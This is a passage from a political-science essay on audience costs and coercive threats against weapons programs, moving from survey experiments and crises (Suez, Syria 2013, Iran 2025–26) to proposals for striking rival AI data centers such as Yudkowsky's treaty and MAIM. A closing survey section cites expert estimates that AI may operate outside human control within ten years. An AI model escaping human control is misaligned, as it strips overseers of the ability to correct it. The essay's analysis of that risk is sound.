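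*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, which found that leaders lose more by retreating from explicit threats than from ambiguous ones. The researchers showed 1,001 Americans invented social media posts by a President Smith, who has learned that North Korea is about to use chemical weapons. In one version, Smith only announces the intelligence. In another, Smith promises an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options on the table, and in a third, Smith explicitly threatens to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacks Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith retaliates with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

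When the president used conventional weapons, approval was about the same after the vague threat as after no threat, but significantly lower after the explicit nuclear threat. After the vague threat, people disapproved more of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who didn't, so the public was not pushing the president to use them. Neither kind of threat made respondents more likely to want a nuclear strike.

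Respondents understood from the vague threat that the president might use nuclear weapons, but they didn't treat it as a promise. In a follow-up, 151 people thought nuclear retaliation about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one.

Presidents who made vague threats did lose 15 points in Trager and Vavreck's experiment, which seems to contradict this result. The results probably differ because President Smith always hit back with something, whereas the president in their experiment let the invader win. Voters seem to forgive a leader who hints at one weapon and uses a milder one more readily than a leader who does nothing. A president who says that all options are on the table and then lets the program continue would be closer to the leader who does nothing. But voters might have trouble noticing when this had happened, because a country's stock of enriched uranium grows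 a little every week, while an invasion happens on a particular day.

Vague threats give the target less reason to believe them, because a leader can abandon them without consequence. The follow-up suggests that this loss of credibility may be smaller than the theory implies, at least when a US president is speaking to ordinary Americans.

### Searching for audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked through the crises since 1945 in which democracies had threatened authoritarian states, then examined the ones that seemed most favorable to Fearon's theory. They found hardly any sign that audience costs, the punishment voters impose on leaders for empty threats, had mattered. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played a small part, the public had been hawkish before the leader made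 the threat.

#### Suez, 1956

Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. At the end of October, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and within a week the two countries had accepted a ceasefire and begun to withdraw.

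British voters did not turn on Prime Minister Anthony Eden after his clear ultimatum and public retreat over Suez in 1956. In September, 49% had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops and 34% had supported it. On November 1–2, 44% thought the military action was wrong and 37% approved. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. In December, 53% said Britain had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34% thought it should have continued the operation. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election.

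Many British people had disliked the threat and were glad when the government abandoned it, as one would expect when the public penalizes leaders mostly for belligerence. The Labour opposition criticized Eden for using force, not for stopping. Only Conservatives who had wanted a tough policy from the beginning complained about the withdrawal.

Still, Suez isn't a pure case of an empty threat, because Britain did attack. By December more people thought the attack had been right than wrong, and some may have felt that Eden had made his point. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum, and that an inadequate use of force should increase the embarrassment. American pressure also gave voters someone else to blame.

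#### The Iran hostage crisis

President Carter suffered politically for failing to free the Americans whom Iranian students seized in Tehran in November 1979. At first, most Americans opposed force. Seven in ten were against bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By March 1980, 60% thought Carter should have taken stronger action, and the next month his administration began to threaten military measures. A rescue mission failed, Carter did not follow it with the force he had threatened, and he lost the election to Ronald Reagan.

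Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished Carter for weakness rather than for breaking a threat, since they had become impatient before he made it. That is probably right, but a case like this can't prove it. When the public already wants force, a leader who threatens it and does nothing disappoints voters both by failing to act and by breaking the threat, and polls from the time don't separate the two complaints.

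#### Why examples should be rare

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz explains the shortage of examples another way. If audience costs are large, leaders will avoid threats they might have to abandon, and those who do back down will mostly be those who expected little punishment. The historical record would then contain few leaders who were punished severely for backing down, even if the fear of severe punishment had deterred others from making threats. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, gives much the same reason for preferring experiments to history. The same problem affects the example of President Obama's 2013 decision not to enforce his "red line" on Syrian chemical weapons with a military strike, because more Americans opposed the strike than supported it.

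Snyder and Borghard accept that this could hide some audience costs but think the argument goes too far. The theory requires leaders to face a real risk of punishment, so some should miscalculate and be punished. Leaders do sometimes abandon threats, so historians can examine what happened afterward.

Both points have some merit, so the size of audience costs remains uncertain. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* tries to estimate them by modeling how states start and end disputes, then finding which audience costs would best explain the disputes that occurred. Its results imply that large audience costs make a country more willing to start a dispute, because it expects to stand firm and make the other side give in. They also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it, and this second effect is large enough that higher audience costs everywhere would mean more peace overall.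 The estimates assume that leaders behave roughly as the model describes, which is part of what Snyder and Borghard dispute.

For threats against weapons programs, the historical evidence may count less against the theory that leaders lose support by backing down than against the hope that a leader can use a threat to create support for carrying it out. Schultz's argument explains why we see few leaders losing support over empty threats, but not why dovish publics seemed content when their leaders did back down.

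### Whether the target notices

Audience costs can make a threat credible only if the target knows about them. Fearon cites President Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba in 1962 as one example of a leader making it politically harder to back down. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg concluded that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave little serious attention to American domestic politics during the crisis. During the Suez crisis, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did follow British opinion, and it made him less afraid. After seeing film of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square, he canceled his plans to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war.

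Takei and colleagues repeated the first half of Tomz's experiment from the viewpoint of the country being challenged. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign country objects to a U.S. military base in a neighboring rival country. In some versions, the foreign leader threatens to remove the base by force if the United States doesn't withdraw. The United States stays, and the leader does nothing. Respondents then guessed whether people in the foreign country approved of how their leader handled the situation.

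The share of respondents who expected the foreign public to approve was 29 points lower when the leader had made an empty threat, so ordinary people in a target country can recognize that empty threats are unpopular. Before they learned how the crisis ended, respondents were also 22 to 24 points more likely to expect an attack if the leader had threatened one. This doesn't show that audience costs made the threat credible, since a threat may raise expectations of an attack simply because countries that plan to attack often say so. Respondents were also answering a direct question about foreign opinion, which a frightened government may never consider.

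### Threats by and against dictatorships

Takei and colleagues found no sign of the advantage Fearon expected democracies to have. Respondents expected approval to fall by 30 points for a dictator who made an empty threat and by 27 points for an elected leader who did the same, and they found the two leaders' threats about equally believable.

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most autocracies can generate audience costs too. A dictator may not fear voters but usually fears somebody, such as a ruling party's senior officials or the generals. In her account, a leader's hands are tied if three things are true:

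- Some group at home has the means and the incentive to act together against the leader.
- The group thinks backing down after a threat is worse than never having threatened.
- Foreign governments can see that the leader is in danger from that group.

Her analysis of military disputes found that democracies had no advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The main exceptions are regimes in which one ruler controls the party, the army and the secret police, so nobody can object. Earlier statistical work had seemed to show a democratic advantage, but Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the standard databases consist mostly of disputes in which no leader made a relevant threat.

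Survey experiments in China suggest that the public there also dislikes empty threats. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague, tough talk even when nothing came of it. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that the Chinese government could make backing down more acceptable by giving certain reasons, such as the economic cost of a conflict. Both findings are close to the American results on vague threats and excuses. However, a Chinese leader doesn't need to win elections, so public disapproval makes retreat dangerous only if it leads to protests or challenges from rivals in the party.

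The threatened government faces the same pressures. If Iran's leaders swear publicly that they will never give up enrichment, conceding to an American threat becomes politically riskier for them, whether they fear ordinary Iranians or Revolutionary Guards commanders. Making the threat privately would help them concede, but it would also make it easier for the president to back down.

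## How a target judges whether an unpopular threat is real

When a leader threatens to bomb a nuclear program, the target government has to guess whether the leader will strike if the work continues. Audience costs are only one factor in the leader's decision, which also depends on the danger of the program, the military risks of a strike and the votes the strike would lose.

### A simple model of the leader's choice

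The model below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose the target has ignored the threat, so the leader must either strike or back down. The leader strikes if

*V* − *K* − *D* > −*A*

- *V* is the value the leader places on stopping the program.
- *K* is the military cost of a strike, including the risk of escalation.
- *D* is the political penalty for striking.
- *A* is the audience cost of backing down.

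The left side is the leader's payoff from striking, and the right side is the payoff from backing down. Rearranging gives *V* > *K* + *D* − *A*. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) uses a rule of the same form, with a single expected payoff from war in place of *V* − *K* − *D*.

Strictly, *A* should include only the inconsistency cost, because the leader has already paid the belligerence cost.

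The target can't observe *V*. Suppose it thinks every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that *K* is 60. Public support for the strike lowers *D*, and it may raise *A*, because people who wanted the strike will be more annoyed if it never comes.

| Leader | *D* | *A* | Strikes if *V* exceeds | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about opinion, low support | 20 | 5 | 75 | 25% |
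| Cares about opinion, high support | 5 | 15 | 50 | 50% |
| Indifferent to opinion | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40% |

High support doubles the chance of a strike, from 25% to 50%. The lower penalty for striking accounts for 15 points of the increase, and the higher penalty for backing down (the audience cost) accounts for the other 10. If support had no effect on audience costs, the chance would rise only to 40%.

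A leader who ignores public opinion is more likely than one who follows the polls to carry out an unpopular threat, but less likely to carry out a popular one. The target often won't know which kind of leader it is facing. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should put the chance of a strike at 32.5% when public support is low and 45% when support is high. That difference is half what it would be if the target knew the leader followed the polls.

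Opinion also doesn't change the decision when the leader's interest in the program is very strong or very weak. A leader with a *V* of 90 strikes at both levels of support, and one with a *V* of 40 strikes at neither. Polls therefore help the target mainly when it thinks the decision is close.

*D* may be larger or smaller than *A*. *A* was larger in Trager and Vavreck's experiment on resisting an invader, but a preventive strike should narrow or reverse that gap.

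### When the target should give in

What the target should do depends on both the chance of a strike and how much it would lose by giving in or being bombed. Suppose it would lose 30 units by giving up the program and 100 by being bombed. It should then give in if the chance of a strike is above 30%. It would yield to the popular threat in the table but ignore the unpopular one, which the leader would carry out 25% of the time.

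An unpopular threat can be more dangerous than a popular one, because the target has more reason to test it. Schultz gets a similar result in a more complete model, in which leaders also choose whether to threaten. As leaders stand to lose more from war, the risk of war first rises because targets resist more often, then falls because fewer leaders are willing to fight.

For a threat to work, giving in also has to make the target safer. If the target sees a 25% chance of being bombed even after it gives up the program, it loses 30 by giving in plus an expected 25 from bombing, or 55 in all. It expects to lose only 50 by resisting the popular threat, so it would resist even though it sees a 50% chance that the leader will strike.

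### What observers look at

People seem to consider roughly the things *V* and *K* stand for, though real governments don't assign them numbers. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) studied how people judge a country's resolve, or willingness to stand firm in a dispute. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many traits of the countries at once.

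Members of the American public relied heavily on a country's military capabilities, stakes in the dispute, signals and past actions. In the model, stakes are a guide to *V* and capabilities to *K*, while a public threat is a signal that may raise *A*.

The participants also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, although Fearon expected leaders who answer to voters to be able to make more believable threats. A group of elite decision-makers shared that view and interpreted costly signals much as the public did. Perhaps people judging a democracy in a crisis think first of voters who don't want a war, rather than voters who would punish a retreat.

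Historical data point the other way. Schultz examined militarized disputes from 1816 to 1980 and recorded whether the target answered the first threat or military move with one of its own. Outside the two world wars, targets were almost 25% less likely to respond militarily when the country that started the dispute was a democracy, an effect about as large as that of being a major power rather than a minor one. This fits the view that democratic politics mostly helps to reveal which threats are genuine. If voters mostly made war politically risky for democratic leaders, targets should have resisted democracies more often.

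The result is weaker than it sounds. When Schultz included disputes during the world wars, the effect shrank and could have been due to chance. Democracies may also start disputes with countries that are unlikely to resist, though Schultz tested this possibility and tentatively rejected it. Downes and Sechser also pointed out that many disputes in such databases don't involve a relevant threat.

Both findings could still be right, because democracies may be less willing to fight on average but also less likely to bluff. A person judging an imaginary democracy is thinking about the average one, whereas a government that has received a threat is dealing with a democracy that chose to make it. In either case, the target learns much more from the popularity of the particular strike than from whether the country is a democracy.

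The type of demand also matters. In Schultz's data, targets were much less likely to respond militarily to a demand for a policy change than to a demand for territory or a new government. An order to stop enriching uranium is a demand for a policy change, but a government may not see it that way if it suspects the real aim is to overthrow it.

### Opposition parties as a source of information

A government that makes a threat has an incentive to exaggerate its determination, so foreign governments may learn more from its domestic opponents. Schultz's *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) models a country in which the government and an opposition party each say publicly whether they support using force. The foreign rival considers both statements, and voters later judge the parties by the outcome.

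An opposition party that expects a war to go badly can gain votes by opposing it. That opposition exposes the government's weak position and makes it harder to bluff. If the party expects the war to be popular, opposing it is risky. The party's support then makes the threat more credible, because it is giving up a chance to criticize the government.

Suppose the target starts with a 40% estimate that the threat is real. It believes that the opposition would support 80% of real threats and 30% of bluffs. If the opposition supports the threat, the chance that it is real becomes

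(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64%

If the opposition party speaks out against the threat, the same calculation gives 16%. But if that party opposes 95% of the president's threats, whether real or not, its opposition to this one leaves the estimate at 40%.

The last case may be closest to the United States today. Democratic opposition to a strike ordered by Trump is so predictable that a foreign government can learn little from it. Republican dissent is more surprising and ought to be more informative, but in June 2025 it was misleading because some dissenters praised the raid afterward.

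Schultz assumed that the opposition could comment on a war but not prevent it. In *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, Shea, Teo and Levy (2014) instead model an opposition that can use its political resources to change the government's policy, and they apply the model to the undeclared naval war between the United States and France that began in 1798. When the opposition has this power, the target can learn from the opposition's statements whether the leader will be able to strike, as well as how much a strike would hurt the leader politically. A president gives Congress this power by asking for its permission, as Barack Obama did in 2013.

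### Syria, 2013

In August 2012 Obama warned that Syria would cross a "red line" if it used chemical weapons. A year later Bashar al-Assad's government killed hundreds of people with sarin at Ghouta, outside Damascus. Obama said he had decided to strike but would first seek approval from Congress. More Americans opposed a strike than supported it, many members of Congress from both parties were against it, and Britain's parliament had just voted not to take part.

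In the model's terms, *D* was high and *A* was probably low. By Schultz's argument, the threat should also have been weak, because members of both parties openly opposed a strike. Yet within weeks Syria had accepted a Russian proposal to give up its chemical weapons and join the treaty that bans them.

Assad told Russian state television that "the U.S. threats did not influence the decision," according to PBS NewsHour's *Assad* (2013). He said he was handing over the weapons because of Russia. His denial is weak evidence of what he believed, since few rulers would admit to giving in to a threat. Even if he did act because of Russia, Russia made its offer while an American attack seemed possible and would have had much less reason to make it otherwise.

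In *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, Quillen (2026) describes a book by Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf. They think governments that make threats worry too much about their own credibility and too little about what the target wants and whether it will be safe if it complies. Assad wanted above all to stay in power. Obama had called for him to go and couldn't easily promise to leave him alone, but Russia's backing made Assad confident enough to surrender most of his chemical arsenal.

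This fits the earlier calculation about giving in. Russia's backing made it safer for Assad to comply, and he gave up less by secretly keeping some of his weapons. If a target loses 10 rather than 30 by complying, even a 25% chance of a strike is enough to make complying worthwhile.

Assad may also have expected a strike to do more than Obama intended. He and Vladimir Putin had seen Western governments help overthrow Muammar Qaddafi in Libya after Qaddafi gave up his weapons programs. According to Quillen, they feared the United States was serious about doing the same in Syria. Assad could have feared a small chance of losing power more than a large chance of losing a few airfields.

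Later events also suggest that Assad's decisions depended on more than the credibility of American threats. His forces resumed using chemical weapons, and Trump bombed Syria in April 2017. A year later, a chlorine attack at Douma killed dozens of people, and the United States, Britain and France carried out larger strikes. The 2017 strike had shown that Trump was willing to use force, but it didn't prevent the attack at Douma.

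Quillen reasonably objects that an author who can choose among credibility, motivation and assurance can always find one that fits the outcome. The book argues that Assad used chemical weapons when he felt most threatened, so one might have expected him to use them in late 2024, when rebels were closing in on Damascus. He didn't, though his army may have collapsed too fast for him to try.

Syria is also an imperfect test of threats against weapons programs. Obama threatened to punish an attack that had already happened, and disarmament became the main demand only after Russia proposed it. The case shows that a target may comply with an unpopular threat, but it doesn't show that Assad thought the US was likely to carry this one out.

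### Iran, 2025–26

Trump's threats against Iran were unpopular too, and he carried them out twice. That doesn't refute a model that gives an unpopular threat a 25% chance of being carried out, since events with a 25% chance happen often. A more useful question is whether Iran's leaders underestimated the danger, and if so, why.

#### What Iranian leaders expected in June 2025

The best evidence concerns Israel's attack on June 13, eight days before the American raid. *The New York Times* interviewed half a dozen senior Iranian officials and two members of the Revolutionary Guard for a report carried by Deccan Herald. Officials close to the leadership said Iran's leaders had never expected Israel to strike before the next round of talks with the United States, due that Sunday in Oman, and had dismissed warnings of an imminent attack as Israeli propaganda meant to extract concessions. As a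 result, the officials said, people ignored precautions the government had planned.

These officials spoke anonymously after a disaster, and some may have wanted to blame others. But they were describing their own side's mistake, which makes their account more believable than Assad's.

Iran's leaders seem to have believed that Israel might attack but misjudged when it would. In the preceding weeks, officials had made clear that they thought Israel wanted to strike but would need American knowledge and backing, according to The National (2025). The Supreme National Security Council had publicly promised to respond immediately if Israel attacked the nuclear sites.

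Just Security, an online law and policy journal, suggested three deeper reasons for the error: an inflated sense of deterrence, faith in deep fortifications and mistaken assumptions about Israeli politics. All three are plausible, but they are inferences from Iran's lack of preparation. The officials themselves cited the scheduled talks and the apparent purpose of the warnings. Their explanation gives no reason to think that American polls had reassured anyone in Tehran.

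#### Talks as cover for an attack

Iran's misjudgment of the threat was partly what its enemies wanted. The day before the Israeli attack, Trump said a strike "could very well happen" but advised against it, and said a deal was fairly close. An Israeli official later said Trump had "played the game together with Israel", according to The Times of Israel. Aaron David Miller, a former American peace negotiator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Trump must have known there would be no further talks but "continued to create the fiction" that there would be.

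The extent of Trump's involvement is less certain. In a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima, Miller described the American position as a "plausible denial green light", which sounds more like permission than a joint plan. The Israeli official also had an interest in making the two governments look united.

Leaders who hope a target will give in want it to believe their threats. Once they have decided to attack, they may prefer that the target feel safe, and the target can't easily tell when their aim has changed. On June 19, with Israel already bombing Iran, the White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join in. American bombers struck Iran two days later.

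#### February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met again in Geneva shortly before the 2026 war. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Omani mediators called the talks productive and that the two sides had scheduled another round for the Friday after the attack. This time Iran's leaders could take warning from their experience the previous June.

Khamenei was still defiant in public, and he taunted Trump on social media in the days before the attack, according to an official quoted by WTOP, a Washington radio station. He may have thought Trump was bluffing, or he may have expected a strike and preferred open defiance to looking weak in front of the Revolutionary Guard. His death in the opening strikes suggests that he didn't expect an attack that morning, though the CIA had been tracking senior leaders for months and the attackers adjusted their timing to use its intelligence.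 None of this shows how likely he thought a war was.

Iran had good reasons to think that an attack would hurt the United States. American officials had told Trump that Iran's government might outlast an attempt to overthrow it, and that Iran could hit U.S. forces and block the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). Six months later, they had proved largely right, and Trump was relying on sanctions and a blockade.

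A target therefore has to estimate how much harm the leader expects a strike to bring on his own side, which may be far from the harm it would actually bring. Suppose Tehran put *K* at 80 because it could close the strait, and assumed that Trump faced the low-support penalties in the table. It would then expect him to strike only if *V* exceeded 95, a 5% chance. If Trump himself put *K* at 40 because the 2025 raid had done so little harm to the US, and ignored public opinion, he would strike if *V* exceeded 40, a 60% chance. The different values of *K* account for 40 of the 55 percentage points between those two chances, and public opinion accounts for the other 15.

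Tehran could also have read the polls correctly and still misjudged *D*. The relevant penalty is the one a leader expects after the strike, and Trump had already seen Republicans come to support the June 2025 raid.

Iran was also negotiating both times it was attacked, whereas the target in the model ignores the threat. Iran's leaders may have thought that talking would at least delay a strike. The next government to face such a threat will have less reason to expect that, and may also doubt that concessions would keep it safe. So although Trump has shown that he will carry out an unpopular threat, he may have made future targets less likely to give in.

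## What officials and experts say about striking AI projects

No serving American official appears to have publicly threatened to bomb a data center to keep a rival from building a powerful AI model. The idea has come mostly from AI researchers, think tanks and a former head of Google, and some of them are predicting strikes rather than recommending them. It has still become a recognized position in Washington. In an article for The Dispatch, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) described a debate with a government crash program to build AGI at one end and "military preemption" against anyone who tries at the other, though such strikes would strictly be preventive, not preemptive.

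### Yudkowsky's treaty

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that an AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would track the sale of advanced chips. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took the essay as a call for violence by individuals, but Yudkowsky replied that he meant force by states under a treaty.

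A treaty might make such a strike more popular, since people in the seven-country experiment preferred an international mission to a unilateral one. The treaty's ban would also apply to the countries doing the bombing, so they would look less like bullies. But a government that had refused to sign the treaty would not break a promise by building a cluster.

Yudkowsky's argument also applies no matter who owns the data center. He thinks a friendly democracy's superhuman AI would be as deadly as a hostile dictatorship's, so the signatories might have to bomb a friendly country. It would be hard to persuade voters to support that, since they are already reluctant to bomb democracies.

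### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale. They were concerned with superintelligence, which Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. A state that built one alone might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. In either case its rivals would fear for their survival and try to stop the project. They could escalate in steps:

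1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training run.
3. The rival openly launches cyberattacks on the data centers or their power supply.
4. The rival destroys them with missiles or aircraft.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff is already taking shape. To keep it stable, they want states to build data centers far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside, and tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

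The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But the public would see the two threats very differently, because MAIM relies on a threat to hit a country that has attacked no one, which is usually less popular than a threat to retaliate.

The early steps mostly avoid this problem, because voters can't object to sabotage they never hear about. A leader who gives up on a secret campaign also avoids the political penalty for backing down publicly. Even cyberattacks the public knows about seem to provoke people less than bombs that do the same damage. Public opinion therefore matters most at the last step.

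In an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay covert. A state that can't tell who damaged its project can't easily retaliate, or deter the next attempt by threatening to. But sabotage that looks like an ordinary engineering failure also won't teach the target that going further is dangerous.

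Announcing the steps in advance would help with that, because a president who had publicly promised to bomb a data center at a certain point would find it harder to do nothing when a rival reached it. But the president would also lose public support for threatening force, probably a lot of it if most voters thought the data center was harmless. States could share their plans privately instead, but then voters couldn't punish a leader for failing to follow through.

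### What Stokes recommended and what the headlines said

Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS, was a national security staffer in the Obama administration. His report *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 27, 2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. None of its nine recommendations calls for an attack. The one about stopping China calls for a "scenario exercise to test when and how" the United States might intervene. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, track the inputs to AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

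Stokes's list of possible measures ranges from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and bombing the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before China has one. He notes that conventional bombs could destroy a data center, but that bombing would cross a line the United States and China have never crossed. The French trade article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes his judgment that a strike would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He is less worried about cyberattacks on AGI, which he writes "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

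Press accounts ranged from roughly accurate to plainly wrong. The headlines of Wilkins and The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) both kept the word "consider", but made a proposal to study an option sound like support for it. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a machine-written summary in an incident database, dropped the word. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed that advice to Stokes in its headline, though he did not give it.

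Stokes went a little further at an online event on September 3, where he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. An agency that did this would be preparing a real option rather than just playing through a scenario, even if it hadn't decided to use that option.

The reaction in China shows how easily planning can be taken for a threat. The headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language site 华侨网, said an American think tank was proposing military strikes on Chinese data centers, though the article acknowledged that a think tank report isn't a government decision. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warned that China would answer an attack on its data centers with missiles against the American mainland, according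 to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet SETN. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but China does have missiles that can reach the American mainland.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He also said it would be "the height of recklessness" for the United States to attack data centers over what China might or might not do with them. The second objection would apply to almost any preventive strike, including Israel's raid on Osirak. The first is more specific to China, because Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

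Stokes also imagined that the United States had fallen behind or was about to. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American companies currently lead by several months. If the country that is behind has the stronger motive to strike, that country is now China, whose leaders don't depend on American voters or on winning elections at home.

### Would leaders risk war over a training run?

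Burdette and Demelash of RAND apply the theory of preventive war to AGI. Under this theory, leaders have a reason to attack when they expect a rival to become much stronger soon, don't trust it to use that strength with restraint, and think an attack would work with consequences they could bear. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but more likely if a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one.

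That ranking makes sense because a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and might use it to plan the attack or limit the retaliation, while a state without AGI has to risk war based on a forecast. The case that attracted the headlines, an American strike on a Chinese project nearing AGI, would be the second, less likely kind.

An invented example shows how much the forecast matters. In the model of the leader's choice, *V* was the value of stopping a program. For an AI project, it could be broken down as

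*V* = *p* × *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the project would produce the feared system, *q* is the chance that a strike would prevent it, and *L* is what the leader expects to lose if it succeeds. Let *q* be 50% and *L* be 400. In the earlier model, a leader who cares about opinion strikes if *V* exceeds 50 when public support is high, or 75 when it is low.

| *p* | *V* | Strikes with high support? | Strikes with low support? |
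|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | No | No |
| 30% | 60 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 100 | Yes | Yes |

Public support is decisive only in the middle row. Much of the debate over MAIM is about whether leaders would ever reach that situation, and skeptics doubt all three numbers.

#### How much would a state lose?

James Fearon, who developed the theory of audience costs, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep critical systems off any network, while the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. A country that lost the race to AGI could therefore still deter an invasion. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is similarly skeptical about cyberwar, noting that cyberattacks have never disabled a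 whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to try.

If they are right, coming second would set a country back seriously but not end its independence. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* goes further and says that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, given the American nuclear deterrent. Stokes also thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power.

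But leaders act on what they believe. Mueller warns that fear of a disarming first strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike first. A frightened leader could therefore believe *L* is enormous even if Fearon is right about the technology. Good analysis doesn't always prevail, as when Trump attacked Iran in 2026 despite accurate warnings.

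#### Would anyone know when to strike?

AGI may arrive gradually, and Stokes acknowledges that its emergence might not be a distinct or observable event. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also worked on the cyberattack experiment, thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be more dangerous than its arrival, because states could misjudge one another's progress. She suggests that faster, more open development could be safer.

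Uncertainty could lead to war by causing overestimates of *p*, but it also makes a strike harder to justify in public. A president would have to explain why one training run was intolerable when the previous one, in a similar-looking building, was not. Since the Iraq War, even warnings about nuclear bombs, which are known to be possible, have met with skepticism.

#### Would a strike work?

*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, contrasts nuclear weapons, which require enrichment facilities, with AGI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise. Dozens of sites around the world have these, and the number is growing. Bombing one site also wouldn't erase copies of a model stored elsewhere or what its developers had learned. The largest training runs still depend on a few huge facilities, so destroying one might delay development, but perhaps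 not by enough to justify a war. Voters would probably also care how effective a strike would be, as they cared about the odds of success in the North Korea experiment.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND instead propose making such attacks pointless with a strategy they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. In the formula, resilience lowers *q* for an enemy considering an attack on American data centers, and better defenses lower *L* for the United States if China gets AGI first. Both sides would have less to gain from a strike, and the United States wouldn't need to convince anyone that it was willing to bomb China. However, nobody knows what weapons AGI would produce, so neither government could be sure that its defenses were good enough.

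### What national security practitioners think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the best recent survey of people who might advise on whether to strike an AI project. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 practitioners and experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the U.S. government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

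In the survey, 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. This measures expectations rather than support for strikes. Someone could give that answer because they fear Washington will act rashly, or because they think a strike on China may become necessary. The group is also so small that a random sample of its size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which would leave it uncertain whether a majority held this view.

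The published key findings include no figure on support for striking data centers, but many of these practitioners hold beliefs that could make a strike seem worth considering. Of all respondents, 63% think AGI-like systems will exist by 2032, and 80% think they will by 2035. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years, with the middle half of estimates ranging from 15% to 75%.

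People who fear AI do not necessarily support striking AI projects. These respondents leaned toward caution in developing AI, and majorities favored banning AI from taking military action or escalating operations on its own. They were divided over whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered, and said that no institution was ready to act on a warning sign. An adviser who doubts that the government could recognize a loss of control at home might hesitate to recommend a strike based on intelligence about a laboratory in China.

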